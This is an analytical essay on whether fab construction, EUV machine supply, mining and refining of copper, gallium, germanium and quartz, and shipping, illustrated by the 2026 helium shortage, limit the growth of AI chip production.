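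Money has done much more to increase the number of projects than to speed up each one. TSMC has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants in development. SK hynix moved up the timeline for its whole cluster of fabs in Yongin by 12 years, Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*. But it announced a speedup of only three months for the first of those fabs, to February 2027. Production there is due to begin in October 2027, after the company equips the clean room. The company can start later fabs years earlier than planned because they were waiting for money and demand. The first fab was already under construction, so it had much less delay to cut.

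TSMC has finished the building for its second fab in Arizona and is installing the machines. It expects to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, only slightly earlier than planned. TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, so it can add some capacity without waiting for a new building.

ASML still takes more than a year to deliver a machine after it is ordered, and The Korea Times reports that 18 months to two years is typical for chipmaking equipment in general. ASML plans to make more machines because demand is high, but most of the planned increase comes after 2026.

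Companies can shorten the wait by building before they have customers. Texas Instruments, which makes simpler chips than AI accelerators, opened a fab in Sherman, Texas, in December 2025, more than three years after breaking ground. A second fab beside it was already largely in place and could start production quickly if demand rose, as Bach reports in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site*. An AI chipmaker could do the same, but an empty clean room would save little time unless the company had also ordered the EUV machines in advance.

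## Do mining and refining limit how many chips can be made?

More fabs and EUV machines would need more raw materials. Chips contain very little material, but a few of their ingredients come almost entirely from one country or even one town, and the data centres that house the chips need thousands of tonnes of metal.

### How much material a chip needs

A 300 mm wafer is 0.775 mm thick, and a cubic centimetre of silicon weighs 2.33 grams:

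π × 15² cm² × 0.0775 cm × 2.33 g/cm³ ≈ 128 g

Ten million wafers contain about 1,300 tonnes of silicon. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, at 180,000 wafers a month, would use less than 300 tonnes a year, which would fit on a dozen lorries.

Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches of silicon for chips of all kinds in 2025, according to SEMI (2026). That equals about 118 million 300 mm wafers, which would weigh roughly 15,000 tonnes, or about 1% of the world's polysilicon production that year. The consultancy Thunder Said Energy puts that production at over 1.4 million tonnes. Sawing and trimming the crystals wastes a lot of silicon, but even if wafer makers needed three times as much, they would use only about 3% of the polysilicon. Most of the rest goes into solar panels. SEMI reports that wafer shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 7.4% higher than a year earlier. At that rate,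 the tonnage would take almost ten years to double.

Purity is a bigger problem than tonnage, because wafer makers can't use solar-grade polysilicon. China's share of polysilicon output had reached 93.5% by 2024 (Bernreuter Research, *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage*, 2025), but chip wafers depend more on a few older firms, such as Hemlock in Michigan and Wacker in Germany. Wacker is the only Western company among the ten largest polysilicon makers (Bernreuter Research, *Top Ten Polysilicon Makers Nearly All Chinese*, 2025). Hemlock ranks only 14th in the world by capacity (pv magazine, *China dominates global polysilicon capacity, says Bernreuter Research*, 2025), but the 35,000 or so tonnes it can make each year are more than twice the weight of all the wafers shipped in 2025.

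### Copper for the data centre

The concern with copper is the amount needed. The chips themselves use very little. If each wafer carried two grams of copper wiring, ten million wafers would need 20 tonnes. The equipment that powers and cools the chips uses far more.

Suppose one wafer yields 45 working accelerators like the H100, and each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, for a total of 63 kilowatts. A commonly cited estimate is that a data centre contains about 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, so housing the chips from one 128-gram wafer takes about 1.7 tonnes. Power stations and the grid need more copper. Data centres for a million such wafers a year would need 1.7 million tonnes, or about 7% of the copper that mines now produce annually. They would also have a capacity of 63 gigawatts, more than the world has ever added in a year.

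Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis* that AI's mineral constraints come mainly from power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity rather than chips. Copper is already in short supply in some places. Chinese importers paid a record premium of $220 a tonne over the London price in November 2026, according to S&P Global's *Commodity Tracker* (2026). The premium is only a couple of percent of the metal's price, so it is a sign of a tight market rather than a physical limit on data centres.

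### From a deposit to a working mine

Mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 had taken almost 18 years on average from discovery to production, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. For mines that opened in the 2010s, the International Energy Agency found that exploration and studies took more than 12 years, and planning and construction took another four to five. These averages don't separate permits from financing, so the split below is a rough guess that adds up to 18 years.

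| Stage | Years | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8 | Drilling holes, testing the rock and deciding where to drill next |
| Studies | 4 | Testing how to extract the metal and whether it would pay |
| Permits | 2 | Environmental surveys, public hearings and lawsuits |
| Financing | 1 | Finding investors willing to risk billions on future metal prices |
| Construction | 3 | Digging down to the ore and building a processing plant, roads and power lines |

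Much of this time is spent waiting. A company may leave a deposit alone for years because the metal price is too low. A mine can open much sooner if the deposit is rich and its owner is determined. Geologists found the Kakula copper deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2016, and the mine was producing by 2021. By contrast, prospectors found the Resolution deposit in Arizona in 1995, and Rio Tinto and BHP still had no mine there thirty years later, largely because of disputes over permits and land sacred to the Apache.

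The 18 years also matter less than they seem, because companies already know of many deposits that nobody is mining. For a deposit with finished studies, the remaining lead time is perhaps six years. That is still longer than it takes to build a fab, so a mining company has to guess how many fabs and data centres other companies will build.

### Metals that nobody mines for their own sake

Gallium and germanium are mainly by-products, so nobody opens a mine for gallium and few would open one for germanium. Producers get most gallium while extracting alumina, the raw material for aluminium, from bauxite ore. Germanium comes from zinc processing and coal ash. AI processors are made of silicon, but data centres use gallium compounds in power chips and in the lasers of optical links, and germanium in fibre-optic cables. Fabs also use a germanium gas to grow thin layers in advanced transistors.

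A higher price for a by-product does little to increase supply if the main product brings in most of the money. Demand for germanium was about 343 tonnes in 2025, according to S&P estimates in Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026). At that year's average price of $4,100 per kilogram, it was worth $1.4 billion. Smelters made about 13.8 million tonnes of refined zinc, according to the forecast in USGS's *Zinc* (2026), which would be worth almost $39 billion at $2,800 a tonne. Even if all the germanium had come from zinc ore, it would have added less than 4% to the value of the zinc, compared with just over 1% at the 2023 price. So although the price of germanium tripled, zinc miners had very little reason to dig more.

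*Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) describes a zinc mine in Tennessee whose ore also contained germanium. Its owner suspended operations in November 2023, and the mine was still closed two years later despite the higher germanium price. Processing more zinc concentrate doesn't guarantee more germanium either, according to Project Blue's *US and EU germanium prices surge as material remains scarce* (2025). Germanium output also depends on what is in the ore.

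Gallium supply has much more room to grow. Miners dig up roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, with an average gallium content of 50 parts per million (Schnebele, 2026, *Gallium*). That bauxite contains about 22,500 tonnes of gallium, but producers recovered only 900 tonnes, or 4%, in 2025. They couldn't recover all of it, but if more refineries installed the equipment to capture gallium, output could rise many times over without any extra alumina. For now, gallium output can therefore grow faster than aluminium output, contrary to the usual claim.

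### Why refineries take years

Refining mostly means separating a metal from other elements that behave much like it. Alumina refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, which also dissolves some of the gallium in the bauxite. To recover it, a plant passes the liquid over resins that bind the gallium, washes the gallium off and uses an electric current to turn it into metal. Other plants then purify it to at least 99.9999% for chips. Germanium producers turn the germanium into a liquid chloride, distil it, convert it to an oxide and heat that in hydrogen to get the metal.

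Other metals need far more energy. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, more than an average American home uses in a year. Copper smelters heat a concentrate that is about 30% copper to over 1,200°C to melt it. They then dissolve the impure metal in acid and deposit it again with an electric current, which takes another week or more.

A refinery therefore needs a large power connection, equipment that survives acids or caustic soda, and permission to handle the waste. Engineers also have to adjust the chemistry to each ore, often in a small pilot plant first. Customers then test the metal before they rely on it. Kitco reports that METLEN, a Greek aluminium producer, has started a gallium pilot plant and aims to produce 50 tonnes a year by 2028.

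China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 important minerals that the International Energy Agency tracks, with an average share of about 70%. Its ore deposits are not the main reason. Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026) quotes analysts who say the shortage of rare earths, which go into the magnets of many electric motors, comes from a lack of processing rather than a lack of ore. By the end of September 2026, the oxide of one rare earth, dysprosium, cost 16 times as much in Europe as in China.

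Refining capacity can grow quickly when companies are willing to lose money on it. After the polysilicon price peaked at $39 per kilogram in 2022, Chinese firms expanded their capacity to about 3.25 million tonnes by the end of 2024, over twice what the world made in 2025. The price then fell below $4.50. Western investors in gallium have reason to fear a similar price collapse, because China can make 1,600 tonnes a year but made only 900 in 2025. A consultant at CRU told Reuters that new projects will probably need government support such as guaranteed minimum prices.

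### What the export controls did

China made 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025, and about 69% of the world's germanium. In August 2023 its government began requiring licences for exports of both metals, and in December 2024 it banned sales to the United States in response to American controls on chip technology. It suspended the ban in November 2025 after a trade truce. In November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military users, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

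The truce did little to restore supply. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026) report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China exported 94% less gallium metal in 2025 than in 2024, and that exports had not recovered by May 2026. The price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April, while the price inside China hardly changed. By September, gallium and germanium cost nine to ten times as much as in 2023. Powers-Riggs and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lack of exports, including a backlog of licence applications and China wanting to keep leverage over Washington, but can't tell which is right.

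Even so, American factories did not run out of gallium. Schnebele estimates that they used 19 tonnes in 2025, slightly more than the year before, while imports more than doubled to 25 tonnes. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) also finds that the controls didn't reduce American industrial use. The USGS had forecast that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would raise the gallium price by over 150% and cost the US economy $3.4 billion, according to *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*. The price rose by more than that, but steady consumption suggests the damage to production was smaller than expected.

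Much of the gallium that reached the United States came from countries that recycle factory scrap. Powers-Riggs and colleagues point out that this scrap was probably made from Chinese gallium originally, so recycling can extend China's supply but can't replace it for long.

Chipmakers are also small customers for germanium. Suppose a fab grows a 100-nanometre layer of silicon-germanium, with 30% germanium, on each wafer and wastes nine-tenths of the gas. Ten million wafers would then need about 1.1 tonnes of germanium, or 0.3% of world demand. Germanium makes up so little of a fab's costs that fabs can easily outbid makers of infrared lenses, as long as suppliers have some metal left to sell.

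Replacing the Chinese supply is taking much longer. Kitco cites S&P estimates that gallium producers outside China will be able to make only 20 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, 678 tonnes short of demand there. Eight announced projects, none of which needs a new mine, could raise this to about 386 tonnes by 2030, seven years after the first controls. Buyers outside China would still need to get 65% of their gallium from China. For germanium, new plants would cover about 48% of demand outside China.

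Some users have adapted faster than producers. One optics company told Reuters that it had halved its germanium use in 18 months by switching to other materials in some products. Others have found this harder because a new material means redesigning the lens.

### One town's quartz

The United States holds the strong position in high-purity quartz, because most crucibles for melting silicon depend on quartz from Spruce Pine. The rock there contains unusually few impurities, and local companies remove most of them with flotation, acids and hot chlorine gas.

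Hurricane Helene flooded the town in late September 2024 and cut off its power, roads and railway. Both producers stopped work. Sibelco restarted about two weeks later, and chip production continued because companies further along the supply chain had quartz and crucibles in stock. This suggests that chip production can withstand a short interruption, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if a fire or flood closed the processing plants for a year.

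Solar companies would probably suffer first. They grow far more silicon than chipmakers do, so they use most of the crucibles. If Spruce Pine's share is 80% and all of it disappeared, the other 20% could in principle be enough for chips, which need only a few percent of the world's polysilicon, but some of that quartz wouldn't be pure enough. Companies can also make very pure silica synthetically, at a higher price, and China's government announced new deposits in Henan and Xinjiang in 2025. Crystal growers would still have to test crucibles from each new source, because a bad one can ruin a crystal that took days to grow.

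### What AI has achieved in mining

KoBold Metals, a Californian company, uses AI to choose where to drill for copper and other metals. Its software combines old maps, drilling records and measurements from aircraft, then estimates which new hole would give geologists the most information. Its best-known project is Mingomba in Zambia. Earlier owners knew about the deposit before KoBold bought a stake in 2022, and KoBold has since used its methods to work out where the richest ore lies. A 2022 estimate put the deposit at 247 million tonnes of ore with 3.6% copper, about seven times the average grade in copper mines today.

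Mingomba is not producing copper yet. The ore lies deep underground, so the company has to sink shafts before it can mine. It hopes to produce at least 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, about 1.3% of current world output, and has been aiming to start in the early 2030s. That would be quick for Zambia, where mines take an average of 34 years to develop, the longest of any country, according to S&P. But even Mingomba, the most famous success of AI exploration, will probably take about a decade to go from KoBold's investment to its first copper.

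Better exploration can find richer ore or find ore with fewer drill holes. If AI halved the eight years of exploration in the table, a new discovery would reach production in 14 years instead of 18. Mines whose deposits are already fully explored would not open any sooner.

AI can help existing mines sooner. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its driverless trucks in Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver. If an ordinary truck works 6,000 hours a year, that is about 12% more. The extra hours raise a mine's output only if a shortage of trucks was the bottleneck, and often the bottleneck is the plant that crushes and separates the ore.

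Software can also raise the output of that plant. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, Freeport-McMoRan used an AI model to recommend settings for the grinding mills and separation tanks. McKinsey, whose consultants helped build the model, reports that the mine then processed 10% more ore per day than in the previous quarter and recovered one percentage point more of the copper. This is weak evidence, because the ore might have changed between the two quarters.

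Small gains like these could still matter more than a new mine. About four-fifths of the world's copper passes through plants like Bagdad's, which recover nearly 90% of the metal in the ore. If all of them recovered one percentage point more, they would produce about 200,000 extra tonnes a year, two-thirds of what KoBold hopes to get from Mingomba. They could do this within a few years, without new mining permits.

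Old mining waste is another fairly quick source of metal. In 2024, Freeport got about 97,000 extra tonnes of copper from piles of rock it had once considered exhausted, using better data on where metal remained and covers that keep the piles warm. The Belgian company Umicore is working with a Congolese firm to get more germanium from mining waste. AI may help such companies choose the right treatment, but they still need the plants to carry it out.

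### Binder's case that minerals won't run short

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks raw materials wouldn't stop a fully automated economy from doubling about once a year (*The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, 2026). He finds that iron and aluminium are so abundant that they hardly limit growth. Copper is harder to supply because miners use the best ore first. The average grade has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

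Binder estimates how poor the ore would become as the economy grows:

| Size of economy | Copper in the poorest ore needed | Mining equipment and buildings per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

These increases have little effect on growth because mining makes up only about 4% of the supply chain for investment. More expensive metal mining lowers the maximum growth rate in Binder's model by about 0.02, from 0.788 a year. The doubling time (ln 2 divided by the growth rate) rises from 10.6 months to 10.8, so falling ore grades would delay each doubling by about a week.

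Manufacturers can also use aluminium instead of copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that oil is the only resource that would truly run short. Switching from oil to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would slow growth but not stop it.

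The geology in this argument seems right, but the model is weaker because it measures industries in dollars, so a shortage of gallium barely shows up in it. Binder concedes a similar problem for chips, saying in a comment that he could be missing bottlenecks "hidden within a larger sector". He doesn't examine gallium or germanium, or discuss high-purity quartz.

Mines also take longer to build than Binder assumes. He uses an average delay of six months between making a structure and using it. For a mine that takes three years to build, the average delay is about 18 months, because the company spends the money gradually. To account for the growth lost during the delay, Binder multiplies the cost of a structure by e^(growth rate × delay). At his growth rate of 0.59 a year, the longer delay raises this factor from 1.34 to 2.42, which makes the adjusted cost of the mine's structures about 80%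 higher. This increase is similar to the one from poorer ore, and mining is still a small part of the total. Long construction times therefore don't refute Binder if the economy already has enough mines under construction to keep up.

### Two years and twenty

Today's economy does not have those mines. People have dug up about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, and most of it is still in use. Doubling the amount in use would take 35 years at the current output of 23 million tonnes a year, so doubling it in one year would require mines to produce 35 times as much. The actual increase needed would be smaller, because an automated economy would need more factories but not twice as many household pipes, and it could use aluminium for much of the wiring. But nobody could expand mining on anything like that scale in two years. Binder himself expects total output to take several years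 to double at first, because industry would have to build the mines and machine factories needed for fast growth.

Chip production will need relatively little from mines over the next two years. If data centres add 20 gigawatts a year, they will need about 540,000 tonnes of copper a year, or 2.3% of mine output, and their builders can outbid most other buyers. Polysilicon and gallium plants also have spare capacity. An export ban could still stop a particular factory, but shortages of fabs and EUV machines will limit ordinary growth in chip production long before shortages of metal do.

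Whether mining and refining limit chip production over the next twenty years depends on how fast the industry grows. At 14% a year, the rate SEMI expects for advanced capacity, the industry would become about 14 times as large. If data centres grew at the same rate, they would go from using 2.3% of today's copper output to about 32%. That would require many new mines, more recycling and a lot of aluminium in place of copper, but 20 years is long enough for companies to open the mines, including some at deposits that AI has yet to find.

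With annual doubling, data centres would need three-quarters of today's copper output after five years. A whole economy that doubled every year would be 10 times its present size in a little over three years. At that size, Binder's estimates put copper ore close to a grade of about 0.1%. Below that grade, the metal no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. His evidence therefore covers about three doublings with today's methods. Twenty annual doublings would make the economy a million times as large, and we can't tell from estimates of today's ores whether that is possible.

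Gallium supply would need to change just as quickly. If demand keeps growing at the 12% a year that S&P expects until 2030, it will take about 28 years to rise from the 900 tonnes produced in 2025 to the 22,500 tonnes contained in the bauxite mined each year. If demand doubles every year, it will reach that level in less than five years, and by then almost every alumina refinery in the world would need equipment to capture gallium.

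## Does shipping slow chip production, and what did the 2026 helium shortage show?

Mined and refined materials may have to travel to a factory on another continent. These journeys take less time than people might expect, and companies can mostly plan around them. A closed shipping route is much harder to plan around, as chipmakers found in 2026, when a war cut off almost a third of the world's helium supply.

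### How long the journeys take

Companies choose between air and sea mainly by comparing the cost of freight with the value of the goods. Flying a kilogram across the Pacific costs very roughly $5, so a two-kilogram AI accelerator that sells for $30,000 can fly for about $10, or 0.03% of its price. Copper concentrate is worth about $3 a kilogram, which is less than the cost of flying it.

Chips therefore go by air and arrive within days. Ores, bulk chemicals, gases and most building equipment go by sea, which takes three to seven weeks door to door. EUV machines are heavy but valuable enough to send by air, in pieces that fill several cargo planes.

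The table below adds up the travel time in one plausible chain. The travel times are rough estimates, and the production times follow the earlier estimates for each stage.

| Stage | Days in production | Days travelling to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon in Germany | 10 | 45, by sea |
| Blank wafers in Japan | 32 | 3, by air |
| Processors in Taiwan | 120 | 1, by lorry |
| Testing and packaging in Taiwan | 75 | 4, by air |
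| Server racks in Mexico | 28 | 4, by lorry to Texas |
| Total | 265 | 57 |

Travel takes 57 of the 322 days, or 18%. But 45 of those days are the polysilicon's voyage, and wafer makers keep enough polysilicon in stock to avoid waiting for a particular ship. Once the blank wafer leaves Japan, travel takes only 12 of the remaining 235 days, or 5%. The memory's flight from South Korea adds no time to the total because the processor is still in the fab.

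A long voyage doesn't reduce throughput either. A fab that uses 10 tonnes of a chemical a week still receives 10 tonnes a week if the voyage takes six weeks instead of four, but by Little's law the supplier needs 60 tonnes at sea instead of 40.

Shipping also adds little to the time it takes to build a fab or a data centre. A large transformer may spend six weeks at sea, but the buyer may have waited two years or more for the manufacturer to build it.

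### What logistics software could save

Routing software can help a shipment avoid a crowded port or a missed connection, but the ship still has to cross the ocean at about 35 kilometres an hour. Customs software can classify goods, fill in forms and catch mistakes before they arrive. AI should be good at this, which is useful because a shipment with the wrong code can wait for days. Some chips and materials also need an export licence, which can take far longer, and an official still has to decide whether to grant it.

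If all this software together halved the 12 days of travel after the blank wafer leaves Japan, the chip would arrive six days sooner, which is 2.6% of the 235 days. The owner would also save interest. At 8% a year, having $100 million of accelerators in transit costs about $22,000 a day, so six days would save about $130,000, or 0.13% of their value.

Inventory software estimates how much stock a company needs. A standard formula is

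safety stock = z × s × √L

Here, s is the standard deviation of daily use, L is the delivery time in days, and z is higher if the company wants a lower risk of running out. The formula treats each day's use as independent. If s is 10 units, L is 36 days and z is 2, the fab needs 120 units. Better forecasts can reduce this more than faster shipping. Cutting the delivery time to 25 days reduces it to 100 units, while forecasts that halve the uncertainty about daily use reduce it to 60.

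But this formula covers only ordinary variation in use. If deliveries stop for months, a fab that saved money by using software to halve its stock will run out sooner.

### Why a blocked route is worse than a slow one

Sailing around Africa instead of through the Suez Canal adds up to two weeks to a voyage between Asia and Europe. A fab with six weeks of stock uses at most two weeks' worth before deliveries return to their usual rate. If ships have no other route, the fab runs out after six weeks.

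Nearly all of Qatar's helium exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. The strait is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea, so routing software can't find another sea route. Lorries could in theory take helium containers to ports in Oman or Saudi Arabia, according to the Middle East Forum's *Why the Iran-Israel War Matters for the World's Helium Supply*, but this couldn't make up for the lost production once the plant had shut down.

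### How the war cut off Qatar's helium

Helium conducts heat very well and hardly reacts with anything, so chipmakers use it to cool wafers during etching. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers and to carry reactive chemicals into machines. About 40–50% of the machines in the fab at Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, use helium, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

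Qatar extracts helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, where the state company QatarEnergy makes liquefied natural gas (LNG). In 2025 Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*.

Sources disagree about when this supply stopped. Tom's Hardware dates the strikes on Ras Laffan to 28 February and QatarEnergy's declaration of force majeure to 2 March. (Force majeure is a legal notice that events outside a company's control prevent it from meeting its contracts.) Official statements from the time give slightly later dates, and they are more reliable:

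- By 1 March, most commercial shipping companies and insurers had withdrawn from the strait, according to Shipping Telegraph.
- On 2 March, Qatar's defence ministry said Iranian drones had targeted an energy facility at Ras Laffan, and QatarEnergy stopped making LNG and associated products, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026).
- On 4 March, QatarEnergy declared force majeure, according to MEED's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers*.
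- On 18 and 19 March, missiles damaged two of the site's LNG production lines. QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years, according to The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026).

The shutdown also trapped about 200 helium containers in the Middle East. They cost about $1 million each, so suppliers keep few spares. Suppliers ship helium as a liquid at −269°C, which slowly warms and turns back into gas. The containers can hold it for 35 to 48 days before they have to let gas escape, according to Fortune (2026).

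A standard container holds enough liquid for about 30,000 cubic metres of gas, so Qatar's exports fill about 2,100 containers a year. If each round trip takes 70 days, this trade needs

2,100 × 70/365 ≈ 400 containers

By this rough estimate, the war trapped half the containers that served Qatar. Suppliers elsewhere could have had helium to sell but not enough containers to ship it. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected supply to be tightest before the trapped containers could get out and collect helium from other producers. After that, he thought, other sources could eventually replace more than half the lost supply, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

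The strait remained dangerous long after the plant could have restarted. The United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement on 14 June. GIIGNL's *Qatar expects LNG exports to normalize within weeks* (2026) reported that Qatar expected that month to restore about half of its LNG capacity within one month of safe passage and up to 80% within two. By the end of June, about ten empty LNG tankers were anchored near Ras Laffan, and the plant had enough working capacity to fill them. *Qatar LNG* (2026), by the consultancy Energy Aspects, concluded that the bottleneck was getting ships through the strait. Drones had attacked two ships there in late June, and two LNG tankers had turned back.

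An attack hit a Qatari LNG tanker on 7 July, and no Qatari LNG shipment passed through the Strait of Hormuz again until the end of the month, according to The National's *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack* (2026). In October, Qatari LNG traffic through the strait was still only a little over 30% of its pre-war level, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*.

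Closing the strait reduced helium supply much more than the damage to the plant did. The missile damage in March cut Qatar's annual helium exports by about 14%, or 9 million cubic metres. Before the war, the world produced 14 million cubic metres a year more than it needed, according to figures in Edison Group's *The Iran war may have triggered the next global supply shock*. The missile damage alone would therefore not have caused a worldwide shortage. Kornbluth said in October that the shortage would likely end "tomorrow" if the strait opened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026). QatarEnergy would still need a month or two to restart, so his timing is too optimistic, but he seems right about the cause.

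### How chipmakers kept their helium

Helium stocks gave chipmakers time to find other suppliers. Richard Brook, another helium consultant, said chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth, while a Taiwanese think-tank director estimated that TSMC had enough for several months. South Korea had enough until at least June, according to a Reuters report cited by Axios. Ships that had left Qatar before the war were still arriving in March.

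Long-term contracts also helped keep production running, according to Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. But a contract doesn't guarantee delivery. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reports that the American gas supplier Airgas declared force majeure in March and told one customer it would supply at most half of the customer's normal monthly demand. One of Polar's three suppliers also rationed its deliveries.

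Gas suppliers gave priority to chipmaking and medicine, and chipmakers could also pay more than most other customers. By April, South Korean companies were paying premiums, mainly for American helium.

The switch to American supply was large and fast. Taiwan's chipmakers had become very dependent on Qatar, which supplied nearly 88% of their imports of rare gases (helium and its relatives, such as neon) in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Taiwan News reports how the shares changed:

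| Importer | Period in 2026 | From the US, 2025 → 2026 | From Qatar, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan (helium and other noble gases) | January–June | under 4% → nearly 60% | nearly 88% → about 30% |
| South Korea (helium) | January–May | about 28% → nearly 56% | 55% → about 34% |

The American share would have risen even if Taiwan had only imported less from Qatar. But even if Taiwan's total imports had halved, a rise from 4% to 60% would mean that it bought over seven times as much from the United States. Most of Qatar's remaining 30% probably arrived before the shortage began, since two normal months out of six would account for about 29 percentage points.

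American helium exports have risen by 70% since the war began, according to CBS News. Some suppliers have been drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns, so part of this increase may not last. China, a small producer, restricted its helium exports from 10 July, according to TrendForce's *China Curbs Helium Exports Amid Global Supply Risks* (2026).

Recycling can reduce how much new helium a fab needs, but how much it helped in 2026 is unclear. Chinese firms are developing systems that can recover up to 98% of the helium they process, according to Tom's Hardware. A fab can't add such a system quickly, though, because the system has to collect gas from many machines and purify it.

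### What the shortage cost

Helium's spot price, which buyers without a long-term contract pay, had more than doubled by late March and tripled by October. Most chipmakers pay contract prices, which rose less. The Japanese gas supplier Nippon Sanso raised its prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

Chipmakers can afford even the spot price. The rating agency Fitch estimates that helium makes up about 0.5–1% of their production costs, according to IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*. At 1%, a tripling of the helium price adds 2% to costs, and a 30% rise adds 0.3%.

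The cost per wafer is also small. Chipmaking uses about 21% of the world's helium, according to TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026). That is about 40 million cubic metres a year, or a third of a cubic metre for each of the roughly 118 million wafers shipped in 2025. Airgas added a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet, which is about $4.80 per cubic metre, or $1.60 per wafer. Even if an advanced wafer needs ten times as much helium, the surcharge would be $16 on a product that sells for well over $10,000.

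Early reports predicted much worse effects. In March, Tom's Hardware said fabs were weeks away from being affected by the shortage, and South Korean officials warned that a long one would reduce chip production. Fitch thought manufacturers could face tighter rationing after about six weeks. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics suggested that chipmakers might have to favour AI chips over less profitable ones.

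There is still no good evidence of a large loss of chip output. Ten weeks into the war, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or production (Hutcheson, in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update*). In June, TSMC said it expected no significant impact. In November, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Polar planned to double production even while one supplier was rationing its helium.

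None of this rules out small losses. Hayes teaches at a university and doesn't run a fab, and a fab can start fewer wafers without closing. But a shortage that stopped many fabs would almost certainly have shown up in chip sales by November.

Other users had to give up much more. Joe Sachleben's laboratory at the University of Chicago, which supports research on breast cancer drugs and Alzheimer's treatments, uses helium to cool its magnets. Its supplier offered the lab half the helium it had used the year before, so Sachleben had to decide which machines would go without. A backup supplier later warned him that it was about to run out too.

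A rough calculation shows why chipmakers could avoid such cuts. Before the war, the world produced about 184 million cubic metres of helium a year and used 170 million. Without Qatar's 63 million, supply falls to 121 million. If other producers replace half the loss, supply rises to about 153 million, which is 17 million short of prewar use. Chipmakers can still get their full 40 million if everyone else uses 13% less on average.

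### Did software help?

There is little public evidence that AI or logistics software made a measurable difference. Companies and analysts explaining how chipmakers coped mostly mention stocks, contracts and alternative suppliers. Hutcheson credits supply chain managers, who presumably used ordinary software to track their stocks and compare suppliers. Nobody has published an estimate of how much worse the shortage would have been without that software.

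Better software could probably have helped most with container planning. Suppose it takes 80 days to bring an empty container from Taiwan to an American helium plant, fill it and send it back. Because containers are the bottleneck, cutting this to 70 days through better planning would allow the same containers to carry 14% more helium a year. Shorter journeys also reduce the risk that a port delay will use up the 35 to 48 days for which a container can keep helium liquid.

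Software was less useful for predicting when Qatar's supply would return. The data firm Kpler tracks tankers by satellite, but many switched off their satellite navigation when crossing the strait. In mid-October, Kpler's data suggested Qatar would export only 0.6 million tonnes of LNG that month, according to The Jakarta Post's *Middle East LNG industry remains hostage of Iran war* (2026). Ras Laffan then loaded more than 2.7 million tonnes. Some of those cargoes may have stayed inside the Gulf, but the forecast still seems far too low. The main uncertainty was whether someone would attack the next ship, and Qatar proposed a hotline between the United States and Iran to check threats and coordinate traffic.

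### What would change if chipmaking grew several-fold

The 2026 helium shortage is good evidence that chipmakers can outbid other users for an input that is cheap relative to a chip and used by many other industries. They could do this even though they had almost no substitute for helium in the short run. Outbidding other users worked partly because chipmakers used only about a fifth of the supply.

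If supply falls 10% short of demand and chipmakers use 21% of the helium, other users can cover the gap by cutting their use by 13%. If chipmakers used 80%, other users would have to cut theirs by half. Many of those cuts would affect hospitals, which use helium to cool MRI magnets and which suppliers also treat as a priority. The price would have to rise much further, and governments might step in.

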